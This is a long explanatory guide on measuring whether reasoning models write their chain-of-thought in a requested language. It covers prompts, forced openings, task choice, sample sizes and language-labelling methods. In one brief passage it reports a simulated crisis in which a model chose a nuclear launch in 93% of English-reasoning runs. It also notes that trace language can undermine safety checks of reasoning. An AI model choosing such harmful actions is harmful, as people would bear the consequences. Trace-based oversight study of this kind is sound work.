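# How to check whether an AI model reasons in the language it was asked to use

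## What it means for a model to reason in a given language

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a working text, often very long, before it answers. In that text the model may try an approach, drop it, check a sum and start again. The text is often in English even when the question is in Korean, Greek or Swahili and the model has been prompted to work in that language. So anyone who wants to say that a model "reasons in Korean" has to check. Two easy measurements are how many tokens of the working text belong to each language and whether the model finishes its output properly. Both are useful, but they establish less than people tend to assume.

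### The parts of a response

Language models read and write text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a documentation page for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". As a rule of thumb, one Qwen token covers three to four characters of English but only 1.5 to 1.8 characters of Chinese, so a token count depends on the script as well as the content. The model produces tokens one at a time, basing each on all the text before it.

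In Qwen's format, two special tokens, an opening and a closing think tag, separate the model's working from its reply to the user. The text between the tags is the reasoning trace, and the final answer comes after the closing tag. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) describes traces that often run to tens of thousands of tokens, with branching, backtracking and self-checking. The target language is the language the model is prompted to write the trace in.

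The model ends its own output with another special token, the end-of-sequence token. According to Hugging Face's *Text generation*, a guide to a widely used software library, the software that runs the model continues generating until that token appears or the output reaches the token cap, a maximum length the evaluator sets in advance. In one of the guide's examples, with a cap of 50 tokens, a reply about cats changing a light bulb breaks off after the words "Then, with". When the model produces the end-of-sequence token, the ending is called a normal stop. Some responses never reach a normal stop because they fall into a loop, repeating the same words or sentences until the cap cuts them off.

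The closing think tag ends the trace, while the end-of-sequence token ends the whole response. A model can close its trace and then keep generating answer text until it reaches the token limit, or it can reach the limit with the trace still open.

In an invented example, a user asks in Korean how many apples are left if three bags hold four apples each and someone eats five. The prompt also tells the model to work in Korean. Between its think tags, the model writes in English, "Three bags of four make 12. Take away 5 and 7 are left." It then closes the tag, replies "7개가 남습니다" ("7 are left") and produces its end-of-sequence token. The answer is correct and in Korean, so if the interface hides the trace, the user has no reason to suspect that the model worked in English.

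Some developers have deliberately trained a model to reason in one language and answer in another. *Think in English, Answer in Korean* (2026) describes a business assistant from Cohere and LG CNS. Early in its development, the model scored 69.3% on Korean versions of problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition when its reasoning traces were in English, and 50.9% when they were in Korean. The developers therefore trained it to reason in English and reply in Korean.

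### Why traces drift into English

Model builders usually teach long reasoning in two steps, and English has an advantage in both. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on questions paired with worked reasoning traces, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

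Jinnai (2026) points out in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* that reasoning data is most abundant in English and that most reasoning models learn to reason in it. Good reasoning traces are scarce in nearly every other language, with Chinese the main exception. When Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, told a model to reason in French, Japanese, Thai or Swahili, the traces that weren't in the requested language were in English or Chinese, the two most common languages in the model's training data.

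Reinforcement learning can then push the model further toward English, even though the scoring program isn't written to prefer it. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard reward. A program extracts the final answer from the response and gives credit if it is correct, regardless of the language of the trace. In the apple example, the program would give full marks because the extracted answer, 7, matches the answer key.

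That sounds neutral, and it would be if the model solved problems equally well in every language. Suppose that it does not. Take a harder Korean problem and 16 attempts at it, with invented numbers: 12 attempts have Korean traces, of which 4 reach the right answer, and 4 have English traces, of which 3 do. The average score is 7/16, or about 0.44. A common family of training methods compares each attempt with the average of its group, and makes an attempt more or less likely according to the difference. (The methods also rescale the difference, which does not change its sign.) A correct attempt gets 1 − 0.4375 = +0.5625 and a wrong one gets −0.4375. Summed by language:

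- Korean traces: 4 × 0.5625 − 8 × 0.4375 = −1.25
- English traces: 3 × 0.5625 − 1 × 0.4375 = +1.25

Correct Korean attempts become more likely, but Korean attempts as a group become less likely, and English ones more likely. In the next round, the model writes a little more English and finds a few more right answers that way, which shifts it further toward English.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) documents this process in a small Llama model from Meta. As the model trained on Ukrainian school mathematics, Ukrainian words almost disappeared from its traces, while its accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose by 17 percentage points. The same model kept writing Chinese when it trained on Chinese problems, and Japanese when it trained on Japanese ones. The drift is a strong tendency, and how far it goes depends on the combination of model and language. *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation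 of medical models, gives a small example of this variation. One model wrote its traces mostly in Japanese for Japanese questions, but all seven of its traces for Thai questions were mainly in English.

### Who needs to know

A user who gets a wrong answer to a tax question, or a right answer they do not quite trust, may want to follow the reasoning and find the step that matters, which they can only do in a language they read. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found no reasoning traces in Greek among 1,000 from the models they started with, even for Greek questions. The answers were often correct, but a Greek speaker who did not read English could not inspect or correct the reasoning.

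Developers read traces to find where a solution went wrong. A Korean team that reads English may be happy with English traces, or even prefer them for their accuracy, but it still needs to know which language the traces are in. If Korean traces fail more often than English ones, a score that combines the two will hide the difference, and the team may look for a fault in the mathematics when the problem is the language.

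Some people read traces to check a model's conduct, for example for signs of deception or a dangerous plan. The language of the reasoning may affect the behaviour they are checking. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports a simulated crisis in which a model received the same English scenario each time but was told to do its analysis in either English or Japanese. It chose to launch in 93% of runs with the English instruction and 37% with the Japanese one. A safety check on English reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when it reasons in Japanese. However, an instruction to reason in Japanese does not guarantee a Japanese trace, so a reviewer would want to confirm the language of the traces before attributing the difference to the language of reasoning.

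### Three claims in one sentence

"The model reasons in Korean" can mean at least three things:

1. The visible trace is in Korean.
2. The trace is complete and leads to an answer.
3. The Korean text is what produces the answer.

People move from one of these claims to the next without noticing, partly because in humans they are usually true together. Someone who writes out a full solution in Korean has usually worked it out in Korean. With a language model, each claim can be true or false somewhat independently of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

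Counting tokens by language can show whether the visible trace is in Korean. The count has to cover the trace itself, because the language of the answer is a poor guide to the language of the trace. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, scored the two separately. On the hardest problems, one Qwen model kept its answers in the requested language at least 90% of the time in all eight languages they tested, but its traces reached that level in only three. The apple example would likewise pass a language check on the reply alone.

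Some models mix languages as they reason, so the answer is not always a clear yes or no. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models trained to write most of the logic in English and keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. Whether such a trace counts as Korean depends on how the evaluator defines reasoning in Korean. Models can also switch to a language other than English. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of models in 43 languages, Claude wrote parts of its reasoning in Russian when the prompt was in Kazakh. The researchers could spot this because one of them is fluent in both languages. A check for English alone would have missed it, and a check for Cyrillic letters alone might have too, since both languages use them.

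A model can reason entirely in the requested language and still fail to finish. In a variant of the apple example, the trace is in Korean throughout, but after "12" the model repeats "다시 확인해 보겠습니다" ("let me check again") until it reaches the token cap, and the user gets no answer. This trace would get a perfect score on a count of Korean tokens, so evaluators also need the rate of normal stops to detect the failure.

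Still, a normal stop isn't enough to show that a trace is "complete and leads to an answer". It shows only that the model produced its end-of-sequence token, which it can do after skipping the decisive step, giving no answer, or confidently giving a wrong one, such as "8개가 남습니다" ("8 are left"). Someone has to check the answer too. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, count a response as delivered only if it is correct, in the requested language and properly ended. By that standard, they found gaps of up to 94 percentage points between the problems a model could solve and those it could deliver.

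Neither measurement helps much with the remaining claim, that the Korean text produces the answer. Suppose the model writes a tidy Korean solution to the apple problem, ends normally and answers 7. The Korean sentences may have carried out the calculation, with each step feeding the next. Or the model may have reached 7 in its internal computation, and the Korean text made no difference to the result. The tokens and the ending would be the same in both cases.

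There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a model's internal representations of Korean input become highly similar to those of English input within its early layers, and interprets this as a kind of internal translation. The similarity would also appear if the model represented both languages in a form that belongs to neither, so it does not prove that translation occurs. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer from Korean text alone that the model reasons internally in Korean.

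To find out whether the model's answer depends on the written reasoning, an experimenter has to change the text. They could change the "12" in the Korean trace to "13", let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes from 7 to 8. If it does, the model was using the content of the trace. If the answer is still 7, either the written step did not matter or the model redid the sum without writing it out, and the experimenter would need further experiments to determine which.

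## Setting up the test: prompts, forced openings and tasks

Some choices an evaluator makes before counting any tokens can move the same model's result from near 0% to 100%. The most important are which languages appear in the prompt, whether the evaluator writes the first words of the trace, and which tasks the model gets.

### The language of the problem and of the instruction

A prompt for the apple problem has two parts, the problem and an instruction to work in Korean, and the evaluator can write each in Korean or English. Writing both in Korean, as a Korean speaker normally would, is the right way to find out what such a user will get, but it can't show which part of the prompt the model is responding to.

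Li and colleagues separated the two parts in a test of the small model Qwen3-4B. In their main evaluation, the whole prompt was in the target language. In a separate probe, they gave the model an English problem followed by an instruction, written in the target language, to reason in that language. They then measured language adherence, with a trace passing if at least half of its sampled segments were in the target language. The table gives the percentage of traces that passed, for the released model and after two stages of further training.

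| Version of Qwen3-4B | Language of the problem | Chinese | Spanish | French | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Same as requested | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Released | English | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Same as requested | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | English | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
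| After reinforcement learning | Same as requested | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | English | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 9.2% |

The released model reasoned in Chinese on almost every Chinese problem, but never on an English problem that came with a request to reason in Chinese. Someone who tested it only with Chinese problems would have concluded that it follows requests about its reasoning language, when it was probably just matching the problem's language. It almost never did that in Spanish, French or Arabic. Each of these languages had 1,120 responses to prompts written entirely in it, and only one trace across all three passed, in Spanish.

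After fine-tuning on 43,218 traces in six languages, the model almost always reasoned in the language of the problem, but it improved much less at following requests to reason in a different one. The training examples paired each problem with a trace in the same language, so they didn't teach the model to switch languages on request. Russian was an exception, for reasons that are unclear. Requests for Russian worked on 94.2% of English problems after fine-tuning, but on only 9.2% after reinforcement learning. An evaluator who tested only Russian after fine-tuning would have missed that the model lacked this ability in the other four languages and would mostly lose it in Russian at the next stage.

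The two rows for each version come from different problem sets. The main evaluation used 70 problems with 16 responses each, and the probe used 30 problems with four responses each, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute values. Gaps of a point or two mean little, but a gap between 99.6% and 0% is too wide for the choice of problems to explain, especially since both sets come from the same two mathematics competitions. Difficulty doesn't explain why the model stayed in English either, because after fine-tuning it solved 54% to 59% of the English problems when the request was for Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, and 47% when it was for Russian.

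Other models respond differently to the same kind of prompt. Qi and colleagues tested Distilled-R1-32B, a larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on competition mathematics. On English problems, a request for Russian produced Russian in nearly every case and a request for Chinese produced Chinese in 88%, but a request for French produced only English and a request for Japanese produced mostly Chinese. When asked for German, the model reasoned in German on 96% of German problems, 30% of English ones and 16% of French ones. Evaluators therefore need to test whether the problem or the instruction has more influence for each model and language. The easiest way is to run both versions of the prompt.

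Translating a problem can also make it harder or easier, which would make comparisons between languages less reliable. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the released Qwen3-4B found the same problems difficult in each pair of languages. The average correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean a perfect match, and the lowest was 0.82, for Arabic and Russian. These correlations suggest that mistranslations of individual problems had little effect on which ones were difficult. The check would not detect a translation that made every problem slightly harder, because the order of difficulty would stay the same.

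### Writing the first words of the trace

Because each token depends on the text before it, a trace that begins in Japanese will probably continue in Japanese. An evaluator can therefore use a forced opening, which is a few words in the target language placed directly after the opening think tag. The model continues as if it had written them. Researchers also call this a prefix, a prefill, "prompt injection" or "prompt hacking", though the last two terms more often refer to attacks on a model.

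A forced opening can switch all of a model's reasoning traces to the requested language. In *大規模マルチモーダルモデルにおける思考過程日本語化の試み*, 佐藤, 朝井 and colleagues at Ricoh (2026) tried to get Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reads images as well as text, to reason in Japanese. When they reworded the prompt, it still reasoned in English and occasionally Chinese. When they started the trace with "ふむ、" ("Hmm,"), every trace was in Japanese, on all four sets of test tasks. Starting with "では考えてみましょう。" ("Well, let's think about it.") worked equally well, although neither phrase mentions Japanese or asks for anything.

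The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on Japanese tasks, keeping the forced opening in place, and tested it with and without the opening. With the opening, all traces were again in Japanese. Without it, 0% were in Japanese on three of the task sets and 4% (one trace out of 25) on the fourth, probably because the model never had to produce the first Japanese words itself during training. Its score on a benchmark of questions about Japanese documents was almost the same with the opening (0.769) as without it (0.772), so nobody could have detected the change in language from the scores.

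A forced opening tests whether a model can reason in the requested language, while an unforced prompt tests whether it does so by default. Which result matters depends on how the model will be used. A company that runs the model itself can add the opening to every request, so it can treat the Ricoh model as one that reasons in Japanese. Someone using an ordinary chat window can't add the opening and gets the default behavior.

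Qi and colleagues built XReasoning, a benchmark of 370 questions in each of 11 languages. The hard questions come from the AIME mathematics competition and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The easier ones come from MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers instructed six open models to think in a particular language, and wrote the instruction in that language. In a second condition they added a forced opening, which in Spanish was "A petición, empezaré a pensar en español" ("By request, I will start thinking in Spanish"). A language identifier, a program that guesses the language of a text, then labelled each trace.

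They also tested one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Distilled-R1, without the language instruction. In the table, "match" is the percentage of traces in the requested language, or in the language of the question if none was requested.

| Prompt | AIME match | AIME correct | GPQA match | GPQA correct | MGSM match | MGSM correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language instruction | 29.8% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 30.0% | 66.4% | 51.2% |
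| Instruction | 48.5% | 17.4% | 44.4% | 25.5% | 79.3% | 50.5% |
| Instruction and forced opening | 90.7% | 8.3% | 88.1% | 19.2% | 93.9% | 48.9% |

Between the first row and the last, the model lost two thirds of its correct answers on AIME problems but very few on school mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter version shows the same contrast. Adding the opening to the instruction raised its language match on AIME from 46.3% to 97.9% but lowered its accuracy from 25.5% to 17.0%. On MGSM, its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

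Most of the loss in accuracy seems to come from reasoning in a language other than English, rather than from the forced opening. Qi and colleagues forced an opening on the English traces too, and these still gave the best accuracy, even when the question was in another language. Reasoning in other languages may have lowered accuracy partly because some traces reached the cap of 16,392 tokens. The Ricoh team reports that its openings reduced accuracy only a little, though it used a different model and mostly easier material.

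Forced openings also make it possible to vary the reasoning language while the problem stays in English, which an instruction alone failed to do in most of the cells that Li and colleagues tested. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, did this with several models, including Qwen3-4B. Their Swahili opening was "Nitaanza kufikiri kwa Kiswahili. Kwanza," ("I will start thinking in Swahili. First,"). They crossed the language of the problem with the language of the trace and scored the answers. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B got:

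- 53.6% right with English problems and English traces
- 29.2% with problems in Swahili or Telugu and English traces
- 2.0% with English problems and traces in Swahili or Telugu

The last figure is far below the first, even though the model could easily understand the question, so its trouble with Swahili and Telugu is not only in understanding questions but also in working in these languages. With English problems, the average for French, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Korean traces was 44.5%, so the drop in performance depends greatly on the language. A forced opening can give an evaluator a Swahili trace almost every time, but the trace may still be of little use.

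### Choosing the tasks

The Ricoh experiments also show how much the score can depend on the choice of task. In one set of runs, 佐藤 and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 18,672 examples of one task, counting objects in a picture, with Japanese traces. In two of these runs, they trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They tested each version on 25 items from each of four sources: the same counting task, a harder counting task with more varied objects, geometry problems and questions about Japanese documents.

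Both adapter versions reasoned in Japanese on every counting item and on no geometry item. On the document questions, one produced two Japanese traces out of 25 and the other produced none. An evaluator would therefore report 100% after testing only counting but 0% after testing only geometry. Pooling all 100 items gives 52% and 50%, which don't describe the model's behaviour on any of the tasks.

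Training on counting examples alone can make a model reason in the new language on other tasks too, if the training changes more of the model. Updating all the weights of the language part on the same data raised the share of Japanese traces to 96% on geometry and 100% on documents. We can't predict from the training task where the new language will appear, so the test has to include tasks that the training did not.

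Task difficulty also affects the result. With the same kind of instruction and no forced opening, Distilled-R1-32B matched the requested language on 94.0% of MGSM problems and 46.3% of AIME problems. On school arithmetic alone, the model would have seemed to have almost no language problem. Easier problems probably need shorter traces, which leave less room for a switch, but the results don't establish that this is the reason.

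These tests often use competition mathematics because the answers are numbers, so one answer key works in every language. But a numerical answer gives little information about whether the model can express itself in Korean, and results on mathematics may not carry over to law or everyday advice. Older competition problems may also have appeared in the training data. Li and colleagues found 13 of their 40 problems from a 2023 competition in the data they had used for reinforcement learning, but only one of their 30 from 2026. Removing the duplicates changed their main results by no more than 3.5 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to know how a model reasons about Korean tax questions should still test it on Korean tax questions, and report results for each type of task separately.

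### How many responses to collect

Qi and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. That makes a run easy to repeat, but it yields only one trace per question, which can't show that a model would write Korean, say, four times out of ten. Li and colleagues instead sampled 16 responses per problem at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to the choice of tokens (a temperature of 0 corresponds to greedy decoding).

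An evaluator who collects several responses to each problem has to say whether a score measures how often the model meets the criteria or whether it does so at least once. On Russian problems, Qwen3-8B wrote 34.6% of its traces in Russian, but for 61.4% of the problems, at least one of the 16 responses was correct, in Russian and properly ended. Someone who read only the higher figure would expect far more Russian than a user gets from a single attempt.

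More responses to the same problem also can't make up for having too few problems. If one geometry problem tends to push the model into English, all 16 responses to it are likely to show that, so they provide much less evidence than 16 independent responses would. Li and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole problems. The 95% interval for the 61.4% figure runs from 50.0% to 72.9%, which is wide for 1,120 responses.

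The Ricoh figures are based on 25 items per task set, so each item is worth four percentage points. That is easily enough to distinguish 100% from 4%, but not enough to show that a model always reasons in the requested language. If the items are independent, a model that reasons in Japanese 89% of the time would still score 25 out of 25 in about one test in twenty.

### What to save

The evaluator should save each response exactly as the model produced it, with the full prompt, model version and settings. Software often removes special tokens when it turns a model's output into readable text. In the apple example, that would delete the think tags and leave an English calculation running straight into a Korean reply. A program might then label the combined text as mixed, or as Korean if the reply were long enough, although the whole trace was in English.

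Token IDs, the numbers that identify the model's tokens, are worth saving too. Running the saved text through a tokenizer again sometimes splits words differently, and then the token count no longer matches what the model generated. The stop reason, which records whether a response ended normally or at the cap, is also worth saving because the text alone may not show this, particularly if the cap falls at the end of a sentence.

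When the evaluator forces the opening, the useful figure is the share of each language in what the model itself wrote. If the evaluator writes ten Korean tokens and the model continues with 40 tokens of English, the trace is 20% Korean with the opening included and 0% Korean without it. The opening think tag may also be part of the prompt, in which case a program that searches the output for a pair of tags will find only the closing one and may report that there was no trace.

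### When the provider withholds the trace

This test requires access to the model's reasoning trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can see it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight models, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this.

OpenAI provides a summary of its hosted models' reasoning if the developer asks for one, along with the number of reasoning tokens. Google also offers summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts, and Google Cloud shows developers how to read the total number of thought tokens. Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese documentation page, tells developers to allow for the possibility that the summary may be missing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the current documentation for its Claude models, no setting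 returns the raw trace, a different model writes the summary, and recent models return no reasoning text unless the developer requests the summary.

A Korean summary is thus weak evidence of a Korean trace. If Claude worked through the apple problem in English and a second model summarised the working in Korean, the evaluator would see only Korean. The token total does not show the language either, because 900 reasoning tokens could be in any language or mixture of languages. The evaluator also cannot work out the missing part by comparing the total with the length of the summary. Anthropic charges for the tokens of the full trace, so the total does not match the text it returns.

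The obvious ways around this are mostly unavailable on Claude. Anthropic rejects forced openings on Claude 4.6 and later models. On its newer models it also rejects any temperature other than the default, so an evaluator can't reproduce the sampling settings Li and colleagues used. Asking the model to copy its reasoning into the answer may lead to a refusal on several current models. If the model complies, the copy is still answer text, which may be in Korean even if the trace was not.

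An evaluator can still check whether the final answer is correct and in Korean, and whether the response finished properly. OpenAI, for example, marks a response as incomplete if it reaches the token cap, which can happen before the user sees any text. The evaluator can also compare how many reasoning tokens the model uses for the same problem in Korean and in English. These checks can support the claim that a model answers Korean questions reliably in Korean. The evaluator should leave the result for the trace's language blank, even if the provider has returned a summary that would be easy to score.

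## Labelling and counting the trace by language

Even when the full trace is saved, whether it counts as Korean can depend on the measure used. In an invented 1,000-token trace for a Korean problem, 450 tokens are Korean, 150 are English, and 400 are digits, symbols and punctuation that belong to no language. Korean makes up 45% of all the tokens, but 75% of those that belong to a language. The trace passes a test that requires at least one Korean character and fails a test that allows only Korean.

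Both percentages are target-language shares, meaning the part of a trace in the requested language as a fraction of a stated total. The pass and the fail are verdicts on language adherence, which come from applying a threshold to a share. To get from a saved response to either kind of result, an evaluator has to:

1. cut out the trace
2. remove the mathematics and code
3. choose a unit, such as a token, a sentence, a window of fixed length or the whole trace
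4. label each unit with a language
5. choose the denominator
6. set a threshold, if the result has to be a yes or a no

Researchers make different choices at almost every step, and then report the results under similar names, such as "compliance", "consistency" and "adherence".

### Isolating the model's own words

If the model reached the token cap before closing its trace, the evaluator treats everything after the opening think tag as the trace. The evaluator excludes words the model didn't write, such as a forced opening.

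Some test setups also add text partway through the trace. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (Bajpai and Chakraborty, 2025) measures how accuracy changes as a model reasons for longer, up to 10,000 tokens. Whenever the model tried to answer, the researchers inserted a sentence in the language under test, such as "Let me re-think my reasoning from scratch". A long trace may contain several of these sentences, and counting them would credit the model with target-language text it didn't write.

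Formulas look much the same in every language and can confuse programs that identify languages. Barua and colleagues found that detection was inconsistent on short non-English texts with mathematical notation, so in the tests with English reasoning they told the models to write their final solutions in English too. Before labelling a trace, they removed code blocks, symbols, formatting and anything in LaTeX, the usual markup for formulas. Zhang and colleagues removed only mathematics between markers such as dollar signs, so a calculation typed as plain text, like "3 × 4 = 12", would stay in.

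Cleaning can also remove too much. A code block may contain comments in Korean, and on a programming task those comments could be a large part of what a Korean reader can follow. Recording how much text the cleaning removed is useful, especially when comparing different kinds of task.

### Why one token is usually too little

Labelling each token separately is difficult because many tokens could belong to several languages. "Sin" is an English noun, the Spanish word for "without" and the name of a mathematical function. "Total" and "normal" are words in both English and Spanish. A piece of a word, like "tion", could come from English or French. A reader would settle most of these cases from the neighbouring words, but a program that processes each token in isolation can't use them.

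In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) split traces into sentences, labelled each sentence using the language identifier GlotLID, and calculated how much of the trace was in the requested language. They also calculated this share by token. The table gives some of their results for Distilled-R1-32B on general-knowledge questions, where the trace was forced to open in the requested language.

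| Requested language | Share by sentence | Share by token |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 46% |
| French | 97% | 17% |
| Spanish | 96% | 32% |
| Korean | 97% | 85% |
| Japanese | 73% | 68% |
| Bengali | 91% | 7% |

If 96% of the sentences in the English row are in English, a token share of 46% reflects the method more than the model. The token method also changes how the languages rank. French scores higher than Japanese by sentence but far lower by token, so someone with only the token figures would conclude that the model can hardly keep to French.

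Zhao and colleagues suggest that the token figures are lower because the language of a single token is hard to identify and because sentences contain borrowed or quoted words. Korean probably scores well because it has its own alphabet. Bengali's 7% is harder to explain, since its script is also distinctive. The tokenizer may break Bengali words into pieces too small to recognise.

Longer units also have problems. If every sentence counts equally, "Okay." has as much weight as a 40-word explanation. Thai doesn't normally mark the end of a sentence with a full stop, so a program may fail to find where sentences end. Windows of fixed length avoid both problems. Bajpai and Chakraborty used windows of 32 tokens, and Barua and colleagues used chunks of 128 characters. However, a window that begins in one language and ends in another still gets only one label.

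A reasonable compromise is to label sentences and count tokens. The program identifies the language of each sentence, gives that label to every token in the sentence that contains letters, and treats digits and symbols as neutral. A short "Okay." then adds one or two tokens to the English total, and "sin" takes its language from the sentence around it. This method could produce counts like the 450, 150 and 400 in the invented trace. Some languages need more tokens than others to express the same thing, so the counts don't directly measure how much content is in each language.

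### Labelling by script

The simplest way to label text is by its writing system. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, makes it easy for a program to tell Thai letters from Latin ones. He, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*, sorted each token in a trace into one of three groups: the script of the target language, Latin script, or neutral, which covers digits, punctuation, mathematical symbols and spaces. They then calculated:

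target-script ratio = target tokens / (target tokens + Latin tokens)

On school mathematics problems in Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Telugu, the ratio was 98.81% for Qwen3-4B but averaged 27.43% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's ratio was below 5% in every language except Chinese. A rough method is good enough to detect differences that large, and this one is fast and easy to reproduce.

The ratio uses Latin script as a stand-in for English, so it can't separate English from other languages that use the Latin alphabet. "La suma total es 12" and "The total sum is 12" would both be 100% Latin. Accents and letters like "ñ" don't help much, since many Spanish sentences have none. He and colleagues also tested their models on French and Swahili problems, but they limited the script analysis to the four languages with other writing systems. Even in those languages, a Latin-letter variable such as *x* may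 count as English if the formulas are still in the trace.

Japanese and Chinese are hard to tell apart because Japanese uses many Chinese characters. For example, 数学 means "mathematics" in both languages. You can usually recognise Japanese by its hiragana, characters it uses for word endings and grammatical particles, which Chinese doesn't use. Nearly every Japanese sentence contains some hiragana, but a single token may not, so Jinnai didn't try to separate the two languages in an analysis of individual tokens and reported only English and non-English.

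Confusing Chinese with Japanese can hide a real failure. When Barua and colleagues forced two DeepSeek models to reason in Japanese, only 36.7% of the smaller model's traces and 25.3% of the larger model's passed their language check. The researchers read some of the traces and found that the models often switched to Chinese.

### Labelling with a language identifier

A language identifier can separate Spanish from English because it uses spelling as well as script. Most identifiers compare short sequences of letters with the sequences typical of each language, so they work better on a sentence than on a single word. Common ones include langid, langdetect, Lingua, GlotLID and models built with the fastText library.

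The result depends on which languages the identifier can choose from. Li and colleagues limited langid to the six languages in their main evaluation. This prevents mistakes such as labelling a Spanish sentence as Galician, but it also means that a sentence in any other language gets one of the six labels, so a trace written entirely in Swedish would be counted as containing no Swedish. They therefore had to add Icelandic, Swedish, Swahili, Tamil and Urdu to the list when they tested those languages.

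An identifier can mislabel closely related languages even when both are on its list. Zhang and colleagues found that langdetect systematically labels Malay as Indonesian, so they decided in advance to accept either label for either language. This keeps genuine Malay traces from failing the check, but a model that answers a request for Malay in Indonesian also passes. Even with this rule, when the request was for Malay, only 56.8% of Qwen3-8B's traces on the hardest problems passed.

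Some identifiers also give a confidence score. Barua and colleagues labelled some chunks by script, requiring at least 75% of the letters to be in the target script, and others with Lingua. They discarded any chunk labelled with less than 90% confidence. This removes doubtful labels, but it is also likely to remove chunks that are half French and half English, which would make the trace look less mixed than it is.

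They also removed duplicate chunks, which affects the result for traces that loop. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of French and then repeats one English sentence until it reaches the cap, removing duplicates keeps that sentence from dominating the language shares. The shares then measure how much of the distinct text is in each language, while a count with duplicates measures how much of the model's total output is in each. Either can be useful, as long as the evaluator says which one is reported.

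### Using another model as a judge

The third option is to ask another language model what language the trace is in. This model can use the meaning of the text, and it can recognise that a trace is mixed without choosing one label for each sentence. But it costs more to run, and its answers may change when the developer updates it.

Li and colleagues used a judge to check their language identifier. The judge scored 609 non-English traces without seeing the identifier's results. The two sets of target-language shares had a correlation of 0.979 and differed by 5.7 percentage points on average.

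This is good evidence that langid measured the share well, but weaker evidence for the pass-or-fail verdicts based on it. If langid puts a trace at 52% Spanish and the judge puts it at 47%, the difference is smaller than average, but under a rule that requires at least half, the trace passes with langid and fails with the judge. The correlation could also be very high if most traces were almost entirely in one language, even if the two methods often disagreed about the mixed ones. To validate the verdicts, an evaluator would need to check how often the two methods agree on pass or fail, using a set that includes many traces near the threshold. A person who reads both languages should also check some of those traces, since the judge can be wrong too.

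The judge also helped to explain a score of 0% for Swahili, which might mean that the model wrote no Swahili or that the identifier is bad at recognising it. For Swahili problems, langid passed none of Qwen3-4B's traces. The judge labelled 78.1% of a sample as English and none as Swahili, and estimated that Swahili made up 1.9% of the text. Because the judge labelled most of the sampled traces as English, poor recognition of Swahili can't be the main explanation for langid's result.

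### Choosing the denominator and the threshold

Here is the invented trace again, under six rules.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Korean tokens / all tokens | 450 / 1,000 = 45% |
| Korean tokens / (Korean + English tokens) | 450 / 600 = 75% |
| Korean is at least half of the text that belongs to a language | Pass |
| Korean is at least 90% of the text that belongs to a language | Fail |
| The trace contains at least one Korean character | Pass |
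| The trace contains only one language | Fail |

If the model adds 500 tokens of formulas without changing its prose, Korean falls from 45% to 30% of all tokens, but its share of the language-bearing tokens stays at 75%. The second figure is usually better for questions about language, because the first also depends on how much mathematics the model wrote. A geometry problem and a history problem could get very different scores on the first measure even if the model used Korean the same way on both.

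The second figure can mislead when a trace contains little prose. A trace that is nearly all formulas, with three Korean words and one English word, also scores 75%. Reporting the number of language-bearing tokens next to the share makes such cases easy to spot.

The percentage also depends on whether the denominator includes every language. If the invented trace had another 300 tokens in Chinese, Korean would still be 75% of the Korean and English tokens, but only 50% of all tokens in any language (450 out of 900). The target-script ratio has the same weakness because it has no category for a third script. It would ignore Chinese characters in a Thai trace, whether they counted as neutral or went uncounted.

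Researchers combine these choices in different ways. *EfficientXLang* (Ahuja, Vaddamanu and Patra, 2025) uses Target Language Consistency, the fraction of traces that an identifier labels as the target language when run on each trace as a whole. The single-language rule in Zhang and colleagues' study follows the method of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark.

| Study | Unit | Labelled by | What counts |
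|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Token | Script | Target tokens / (target + Latin tokens) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Sentence | GlotLID | Share of the trace in the target language |
| Bajpai and Chakraborty | 32-token window | langid | Most common language in each twentieth of the trace |
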